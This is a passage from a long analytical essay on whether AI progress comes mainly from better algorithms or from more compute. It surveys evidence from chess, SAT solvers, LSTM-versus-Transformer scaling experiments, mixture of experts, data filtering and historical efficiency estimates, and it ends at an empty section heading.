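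Linear programming fits Shulman's view better. According to Koch and colleagues, 64-bit computing made the main difference because it removed the 4-gigabyte limit on memory and let solvers handle much larger problems. One problem published in 2008 required about 256 gigabytes with the methods that could solve it. The first successful attempt took 139 days, while more recent programs and hardware took 16.5 hours. Those newer programs could not have solved such a problem on an ordinary computer from 2001.

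### Surveys of several fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for SAT, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. Where she had no direct comparison of programs, she estimated hardware's contribution and subtracted it from overall progress. This method does not separately count gains that need both hardware and software. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades while the computing spent on it grew ten-thousand-fold, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

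Grace's SAT data contain a hint that algorithms adapt to faster hardware. Between competitions held from 2007 to 2011, solving times for problems from industry and hand-made puzzles fell by 9 per cent a year if they started below one second, and by 24 per cent if they started above 100 seconds. The contrast was greater for randomly generated problems, where types that had taken less than a second took 57 per cent longer two years later, while every type that had taken more than 100 seconds became faster. Programmers may have accepted a slower start to get better performance on hard problems, which would be a disadvantage on a computer that can finish only easy ones. But these figures are for the easier problems within each type, and Grace found no such pattern among the harder ones.

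The range of 49 to 94 per cent for computing power's share of progress comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). It is the share of the variation in results that computing power explains, which differs by field:

| Field | Share explained by computing power |
|---|---|
| Go | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | 73–94% |
| Oil exploration | 85% |
| Protein folding | 87% |
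| Chess | 88% |

The protein-folding figure comes from only five programs, and the oil figure from one company, BP. As with chess, the larger problem is that software may have improved over the same years. At the American weather service, the calendar year alone explains 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so anything else that improved steadily would fit the record of forecasts almost as well. Thompson and colleagues point out that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing improves forecasts. Computing power was therefore probably a cause of the improvement, but the experiments don't show that it accounts for the whole correlation.

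Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of progress they attribute to computing implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. Xu likewise counted such adaptation as hardware progress.

Weather forecasting shows why someone might do so. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours. The leading European centre reduced the width of its cells from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Halving the cells in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation, so by that rule the 2016 cells take about 13,000 times as much as those of 1979. If the 1979 computer needed an hour for a forecast, it would have needed about a year and a half with the 2016 cells. Forecasters did not need a new theory to make the cells smaller, but if they had done so earlier, the forecasts would have come too late to be useful.

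Erdil (2023) noticed in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* that progress in many fields divides about evenly between using more resources and using them more efficiently. He and Tamay Besiroglu had attributed 40 per cent of the improvement in computer vision from 2012 to 2022 to algorithms and 60 per cent to compute and data. His other examples are chess and the growth of output per worker in China and India. More pessimistic estimates of China's growth give a split of 75 to 25, which he still considers comparable.

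Erdil offers a speculative explanation based on the formula for research progress that Cunningham and colleagues apply to algorithms. The explanation assumes that performance is resources multiplied by efficiency, and that people invest in both.

- Each factor X grows at a rate proportional to I^λ × X^(−β), where I is the investment in it, λ measures the return on more investment, and β again reflects how ideas get harder to find.
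- If people always put the next dollar where it helps most, investment in both factors eventually grows at the same rate, g.
- X can then grow steadily only if the two effects cancel, which happens when it grows at the rate (λ/β) × g.

Each factor therefore contributes in proportion to its own λ/β, and an even split means this ratio is about the same for resources and efficiency. Erdil admits there is no good reason to expect this in advance.

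Erdil's model also rules out adaptation from the start, because it assumes that resources and efficiency multiply. An even split can occur alongside a good deal of adaptation. In the SAT test, new hardware alone and new software alone each led to 37 more problems being solved, but another 37 required both.

### How the choice of fields affects the results

A reader of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that Christiano had chosen an unrepresentative field. The reader argued that a field with an unusually long history has progressed unusually slowly, and that a clean, steady record suggests it never had a huge breakthrough. On this view, chess programs had improved by slowly accumulating tricks specific to chess. In other fields, a single paper may cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, or people may have known the right method since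 the early days of computing, with only hardware improving since. One would need some reason to think that AI resembles chess in this respect before using chess to predict AI.

Christiano agreed that people could start early on board games because there was an obvious approach. But he knew of very few large breakthroughs on problems people already cared about, because people usually find the big improvements before a problem becomes important. He described machine learning, too, as a slow accumulation of little tricks. He was willing to offer similar prizes for factoring, and wanted to hear about fields where more research had led to large insights. He argued that someone who studies many fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who dismisses each as atypical.

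That is a good reason to study chess, but it doesn't remove the bias. A better reply is that a steady record can contain breakthroughs. Koch and colleagues found that unsolvable problems almost always become solvable because of better algorithms, after which hardware and software both help until the problem is easy. Averaged over hundreds of problems, these jumps look like steady progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) partly explains a smooth 21-year record in linear programming in the same way, since the record comes from a benchmark of many problems of varying difficulty.

 

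Other choices make software look better than it is. Grace warned that people tend to report on fields where progress is fast, and that some have a motive for doing so. For example, the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed and analysed the linear-programming benchmark. In the SAT competitions that Grace examined, solving times fell by 5 to 15 per cent a year. By contrast, the solving time for one SAT problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, perhaps partly because of faster hardware, but a researcher had picked that problem afterwards to illustrate fast progress.

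*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that some fields stagnate while others improve rapidly, so no average over a few well-documented fields is likely to predict the next one. The choice of fields matters less for the narrower question of whether new programs work on old computers, because outside chess only the SAT test addresses it directly:

| Field | Design | Split | Can it detect adaptation? |
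|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Both generations of solver on both computers | A third of the gain from hardware alone, a third from software alone, a third only from both | Yes, though the choice of problems affects the size |
| Linear programming | Both generations on the new computer, hardware measured separately | Hardware 20 times, software 9 times | No |
| Mixed-integer programming | Same as for linear programming | Hardware 20 times, software 50 times, plus problems only new solvers finish | No |
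| Six areas surveyed in 2013 | Mostly past records, with hardware's share estimated | Software gains 50–100% as large as hardware gains | No, apart from hints in the SAT data |
| Chess, Go, weather, proteins, oil | Correlation between results and computing power | Computing power explains 49–94% | No, it counts adaptation as hardware |
| Computer vision | Division of past gains | Algorithms 40%, compute and data 60% | No |

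## Language models: old and new designs trained at several scales

Swap tests are easier with neural networks than with chess programs or logic solvers because the experimenter doesn't need an old computer. They can train an old design and a new one on the same modern chip, first with a small amount of compute and then with larger amounts, to see whether the new design's advantage grows.

### A 1989 network with modern training

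In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, whose short program EXO Labs later adapted for its Pentium II, rebuilt a 9,760-parameter network that Yann LeCun and others had trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcode digits. He described the result in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. He could train his faithful copy about 3,000 times faster than the original. *LeCun 1989 CNN*, an online demonstration of the network, lists a test error of 5.0 per cent for the original and 4.09 per cent for the copy.

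Karpathy then added newer methods, including the Adam optimiser, which chooses a separate step size for each parameter; data augmentation, which trains the network on slightly altered copies of the images; and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. These methods cut the error by 60 per cent. According to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a version of the exercise for students, such changes don't affect how long the finished network takes to run. A 1989 computer could therefore have run the better network as fast as the original.

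This is only a partial counterexample to the idea that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware. Karpathy kept the size of the network fixed but not the amount of training, and both dropout and data augmentation usually need more passes through the data. Each extra pass would have taken a long time on a machine 3,000 times slower. He also used only one network size, so we can't tell whether the same methods help more on larger networks.

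### LSTMs against Transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained language models of many sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know what could explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design that replaced it.

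The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues trained all of them on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each design. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

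No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which they put at 1.9. The part above the floor, the reducible loss, fell with compute C as follows:

- For the LSTM it was 39.7 × C^−0.067.
- For a Transformer with the components in common use today it was 86.2 × C^−0.093.
- For a "Retro" Transformer with several components changed back to those of 2017 it was 74.9 × C^−0.089.

The LSTM's exponent is 0.72 times the modern Transformer's, close to the ratio of 0.75 in the invented example of two crossing curves. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes the Transformer roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute of notable models in 2017, the fitted curves give a factor of about 77.

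A 1990s computer that performed 100 million operations per second would have needed about four months for 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the program fitted in memory, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer at that scale would have had the same effect as using about eight times as much compute. But FLOP counts don't capture one of the Transformer's main advantages, which is that it can process a whole passage at once during training, while an LSTM must process tokens one at a time. This makes good use of a graphics chip but would have helped little on a single-core 1990s processor.

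The growth from 7.9 to 77 looks like evidence that the Transformer suits large computers. The chess results suggest caution, though, because there the same improvement in playing strength was worth more compute wherever extra compute added less. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer show something similar:

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's reducible loss | Retro Transformer's reducible loss | Difference | Extra compute the LSTM needs to catch up |
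|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.82 | 0.54 | 14 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 1.87 | 0.60 | 62 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.24 | 0.57 | 280 times |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 1,300 times |

The difference in loss hardly changes with the compute budget. Because this loss is a logarithm of probability, a difference of 0.5 to 0.6 means that the Transformer typically gives the correct next token about 1.7 or 1.8 times as much probability as the LSTM does. The compute-equivalent gain still rises almost a hundredfold, because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last. The Transformer's advantage in reducible loss also grows when expressed as a ratio, so whether it works better on large computers depends on the measure. Measured by compute saved, the Transformer helps much more at 10²² FLOP than at 10¹⁶, but that doesn't show that its inventors were fitting it to larger machines.

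### Removing one component at a time

To measure smaller innovations, Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They found these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
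| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a better way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

The gains from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. Multiplying them predicts that the four changes separating the Retro Transformer from the modern one should save a factor of 3.55, but together they saved only 1.33. Over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the actual gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts no longer suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the value of the newer engine.

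Since the two Transformers had nearly the same exponent, Gundlach and colleagues treat these changes as scale-independent, though their combined gain is small. Relative to the older components, the changes would have helped an LSTM user with a small budget in 2017 about as much as they helped a large company.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several changes at two sizes instead of one. They trained copies of a small GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps each and measured how quickly each variant reached the standard model's final loss:

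| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The previous two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of a Transformer's intermediate results, and sparse attention limits each token to attending to only some of the earlier ones. Both made the small model worse and harmed the larger one less. Sanderson and colleagues call these two changes "compute-dependent" and the rest "compute-independent". But the combined gain from the "compute-independent" changes fell by almost half from the small model to the larger one, so by this table they also depend on scale, in the opposite direction.

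The exact figures deserve little weight. At the larger size, sparse attention had a final loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the standard model, so its gain should be above 1 by the study's own definition. The experiments also omitted the largest advances. A member of the team concluded in a piece for Epoch AI that the biggest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but for the Transformer and mixture of experts, that conclusion is based on published results.

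These measurements don't capture speedups from fitting software to the hardware, such as FlashAttention's. FlashAttention reorders the Transformer's calculations so that a graphics chip spends less time moving data between its fast and slow memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, yet its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00, because the amount of calculation stayed the same.

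### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change in Gundlach and colleagues' account is a rule for dividing training compute between network size and amount of text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with fixed compute can train a larger network only on less text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained with it.

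Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference with the Chinchilla formula for the loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the floor, the second is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. Putting both rules into the formula gives these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Compute saved by the Chinchilla rule |
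|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | none |
| 10²¹ | 8 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 2 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8 times |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 times |

At 10²³ FLOP, a model that follows the Kaplan rule has so many parameters that its limited size adds only 0.06 to its loss, while its limited training text adds 0.37. Training a smaller model on more text with the same compute therefore removes much more error than it adds. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same model, so the better rule doesn't help.

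Later studies traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake partly to the small size of their models. This gain depends on scale because their rule worked at the scales where people had tested it but became inaccurate at larger ones. Describing the gain as fitting software to larger computers is odd, since people had already been trying to do that and had done it badly. Developers who never followed the Kaplan rule had nothing to gain from abandoning it, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which rule many developers used.

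### Adding up the gains

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to Transformers trained by the Kaplan rule contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in orders of magnitude. Most of the factor of 2.6 comes from mixture of experts, which they did not test but assumed to contribute a factor of 2.

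These numbers are from the latest version of the paper. The first version, posted in November 2025, gave 6,930 instead of 3,360, and later commentary often uses the older figures. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives 91 instead of 77 for the Transformer's gain at 2017 compute, and a total of 21,400 by 2025.

The total gain is far smaller with a small compute budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give in ten years. Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate the gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain by 2025 falls from a factor of 21,400 to 155, and efficiency's doubling time rises from about 7 months to 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers,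 so it is a poor guide to the pace of progress in an ordinary year.

### Growth that depends on the reference algorithm

A fixed design can seem to keep improving as long as compute grows, as in the invented example of crossing curves. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that share one design, which includes mixture of experts, while their compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

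Both measurements are correct. An LSTM would fall further behind every year, but nobody is still trying to keep up by using one, and someone who already uses Transformers gains nothing from the 63 per cent. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore need a stated reference algorithm, and the most useful one for predicting the next few years is the one developers use now.

The zero depends on the assumption that mixture of experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale, which other studies contradict.

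### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the project as short of compute and its extrapolation as heroic. The LSTM experiments ended at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, so a small error in the exponent makes a large difference to the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that contradict the losses they measured.

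Gundlach and colleagues report a statistical error of only 0.001 for the LSTM's exponent. The larger worry is that someone could train LSTMs better. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers. Plain gradient descent was underestimated for a similar reason. Researchers long believed it was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

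The LSTMs also had only one layer, which worked better than two at every size tested, but an engineer with 100,000 times the compute might well choose differently. During training, corrections to the LSTM reached back only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning to use more distant words. On the other hand, every passage was just 128 tokens long. Longer passages might have widened the gap, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that the Transformer's advantage appears mainly later in a passage.

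Results from larger models support a substantial gain for the Transformer, though perhaps one smaller than 77-fold. Sanderson and colleagues used translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller Transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a factor of 23 less. The larger Transformer needed about a fiftieth of the compute to match a group of older networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analyses published models statistically and estimates a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 46. That interval excludes 77, but the estimate is an average over models of very different sizes, and a gain that depends on scale could be larger or smaller at a particular size.

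Earlier studies disagree about whether designs differ in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and others (2017) and Bansal and others (2022), who found that changing the design or the optimiser barely changed the exponent. Theorists have often argued that the exponent depends mainly on the data. However, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in a 2021 study of speech. If Hestness and Bansal are right about language models at large scales, the LSTM's curve should eventually run parallel to the Transformer's, and the Transformer's advantage would stop growing somewhere beyond the range of the experiments.

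Not every network that reads one token at a time shares the old LSTM's disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck et al., 2025) compared Transformers with a modernised LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the modernised LSTM had the lower loss for the same compute. Researchers might have achieved much the same gain by improving LSTMs instead.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts replaces some of the Transformer's layers with many smaller networks, and a router picks a few of these networks for each token. The model can then have many more parameters without doing more calculation per token.

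Early studies suggested that mixtures of experts become less useful as models grow, and one from 2022 concluded that dense models would eventually be better. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, traced that result to two restrictions: the earlier experiments had kept the amount of training text and the size of the experts fixed. After more than 100 training runs without those restrictions, they estimated that a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. They extrapolated that the factor exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

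In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and found that the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models also grows with compute. They predicted a factor of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP and tested the prediction near that scale, which nobody has done for LSTMs. They trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

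Both studies find a gain of more than twofold that grows slowly with compute, though they differ on its size. Krajewski and colleagues' factor doubles over five orders of magnitude of compute, or about 15 per cent for each tenfold increase. Tian and colleagues' formula gives roughly 25 per cent, whereas the gain from replacing LSTMs more than doubles with each tenfold increase. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a fixed mixture-of-experts design would gain 9 to 15 per cent a year on dense Transformers, instead of Gundlach and colleagues' zero. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes theoretical conditions under which extra experts mainly give a constant gain, so the gain may not always grow with compute.

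### Better data

None of these experiments varied the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, crossed public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 57 per cent a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is again far less than the product of the separate gains.

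That factor of 15 is progress at a fixed, fairly small amount of compute, and most of it came from choosing better training text. Patel and Han think their experiment misses much of the value of the newer recipes, because many of the changes keep very large training runs from failing, which doesn't help a small run that would have succeeded anyway. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well.

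In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters of increasing strictness to 670 million tokens of raw web text. The strictest kept 2 per cent. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. Filtering leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same passages repeatedly, while the raw collection still contains something new. A network with 330 million parameters even benefited when Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order.

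Filtering therefore helps most when compute is scarce, the opposite of the Transformer. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already argued that the right amount of filtering depends on the compute budget. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for one of the largest collections, a web archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on the full archive would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than the largest training runs use today.

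### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This can work only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that makes 64 attempts at each problem will almost always have a success to learn from if one attempt in ten is right. If one in 100,000 is right, it will solve about one problem in 1,600, and nearly all the compute will be wasted.

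Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the same training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. It also cites 2025 experiments by Khatri and others in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve.

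Forethought adds that small models plateau at a much lower level than large ones in reinforcement learning, and thinks it fairly likely that the gain depends strongly on scale. But nobody has published a curve of compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning like the one for Transformers. Such a curve would be hard to measure, because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages that also differ between models, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in the training set. The compute needed to reach a minimum level of ability can also fall. If better training text or a better design lets a smaller model solve one problem in ten, reinforcement learning could start to work with an amount of compute that is too small for it now.

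## Historical records of AI efficiency

Few researchers can afford to retrain old and new language models side by side, so most estimates of software progress come from models that developers had already trained. Researchers collect each model's date, training compute and performance, then work out how much less compute later models needed to perform equally well. This method covers much larger models than any public experiment has, but researchers can't control which methods developers used at each level of compute.

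### Fixed targets and fitted curves

One approach is to pick an old level of performance and find the least compute needed to reach it with each later year's methods. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute to match it, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. If hardware performance had doubled every two years, it would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same period.

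The target stayed at the 2012 level, so this resembles Christiano's first match, and the result counts against Shulman's remark. Someone who knew the 2019 methods could have matched AlexNet in 2012 with about a fortieth of the compute. However, the winning design, EfficientNet, came from an automated search through many networks, which nobody in 2012 could easily have run.

For language models, Anson Ho and others fitted a curve to more than 200 published results in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla formula and multiplied the number of parameters and the amount of training text by factors that grow by a constant percentage each year, so that a 2023 model behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than a 2013 model of the same size. Those growth rates are the estimate of software progress. The compute needed for a given loss halved roughly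 every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is the source of the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. (Strictly, 22,000 over eleven years is a halving every nine months, well inside the interval.)

Ho and colleagues adapted their approach from a study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu, who had found that the compute needed halved every 9 months, much faster than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found in the same field. The two studies cover different years and models, but if new methods save more compute on larger networks, we would expect Hernandez and Brown to find a slower rate, because they measured the saving only at AlexNet's level of accuracy.

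### Compute and the calendar rise together

In the data behind the fitted curves, later models are mostly also larger, because developers increased their compute year after year. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of any improvement in performance to attribute to compute and how much to the date, which is a proxy for better software. More data of the same kind cannot fix this weakness.

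Suppose that compute grows 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude, and that the reducible loss of the best models falls by 13 per cent a year. The split depends on the exponent, which describes how quickly loss falls as compute grows:

| Exponent for compute | Share of the fall due to compute | Implied gain from software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | half | 3.2 times a year |
| 0.09 | three quarters | 1.5 times a year |
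| 0.12 | all | none |

All three rows fit the record of the best models equally well. The range of exponents is also plausible, since Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers.

A gain caused by scale can therefore look like progress over time. If everyone switched to a design with an exponent of 0.12 and never improved it again, a researcher who fitted one exponent to old and new designs together might get something closer to 0.06, because the old designs would pull it down. The new models would then improve faster than that exponent predicts, and the researcher would attribute the excess to better software, at up to 3.2 times a year, although the software had not changed since the switch. Ho and colleagues' main formula is similar in that it uses the same yearly growth factors for small and large models, and so assumes that progress does not depend on scale.

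Parker Whitfill pointed out a different problem in a 2025 note on selection bias. The data don't capture everything that makes one algorithm better than another, and developers decide how much compute to spend partly by how good their algorithm is. For example, if a laboratory has two designs in the same year, one three times as efficient as the other, and gives the better one ten times as much compute, the better design performs as if it had 30 times as much. A researcher who knows only about the tenfold difference will overestimate the exponent by almost half. In the table above, that would turn a true software gain of 3.2 times a year into an estimate of about 1.5. The bias can also go the other way, if developers with better algorithms train with less compute to save money. Whitfill's objection therefore makes the estimate of 22,000 less certain without showing whether it is too high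 or too low.

To separate the two kinds of progress, researchers need models with unusual combinations of design and compute, such as an old design trained with today's compute or a current design trained with the compute of ten years ago. Nobody has a commercial reason to spend millions on training the old design. Small recent models are common, but many were trained on the outputs of larger ones, so producing them took more compute than is recorded.

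Developers measure loss on different texts, which makes it hard to compare across models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by using 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because the benchmarks overlap, this puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which is also the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

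The scale itself involves no assumption about compute, but converting it into a rate of software progress does. The paper's estimates of that rate are somewhat higher than earlier ones. They assume that better software helps equally at every level of compute, so they can't be evidence that it does.

### What the gains consist of

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argued that the halving every 8 months is mostly an artefact of this kind. He thinks the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction were very important, but that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have probably saved less than a factor of 10, or about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is no expert on training language models. His figure draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't an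 independent check on them.

Byrnes separates these improvements from several others that people also call algorithmic progress. One is better training data. Another is a set of memory-saving changes that let models handle much longer passages. He thinks these changes are very important but cannot quantify them. Reinforcement learning and image processing gave models new abilities, and it makes little sense to express those as a saving in compute.

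The improvements Byrnes calls optimisations are the most relevant to hardware. Engineers constantly adjust their programs to use more of their chips' capacity, and a well-tuned program may run several times as fast as a careless one. These gains are limited because a program can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 per cent. Its engineers then find clever ways to bring it back to 60. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold gain from software. An outsider sees only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before, and so attributes the improvement to hardware.

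Multiplying the company's figure by its growth in chips counts the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this double counting explains part of a much higher estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. The engineers' work in this example is almost pure software adaptation, since it would have been useless without the new chips. Records measured in FLOP exclude this work, so they understate how much of programmers' effort goes into adapting to hardware, even if their estimates of algorithmic progress are too high.

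As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a program by Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the original in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, and other splits would fit just as well, but his split shows that slow progress in learning algorithms is compatible with a steep fall in cost.

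Patel and Han measured a similar split in the experiment described in the previous section, where the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Over six years, the recipe's gain comes to about 24 per cent a year, close to Byrnes's 30. The oldest text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from much larger crawls of the web, and its makers had trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Better text helped old and new recipes about equally. Adding a fixed benefit for the text to a fixed benefit for the recipe accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

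Patel and Han could not use loss as their measure, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. They instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, so their results are hard to compare with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, which concerns loss on standard texts. Training on clear explanations may improve a model's answers to school questions a lot without making it much better at predicting an ordinary newspaper article.

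They think the newer recipes mainly made very large training runs possible, which is close to Xu's idea that new algorithms unlock compute. Their view is plausible, but they base it on their knowledge of how large training runs fail, not on their measurements.

If better text was the main source of efficiency, past rates of improvement may be a poor guide to future ones. Developers can improve their selection from a fixed supply of web pages only up to a point, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can replace those pages. But they cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that automated researchers could choose training data well because they can try many selections and compare the results.

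### The NanoGPT speedrun

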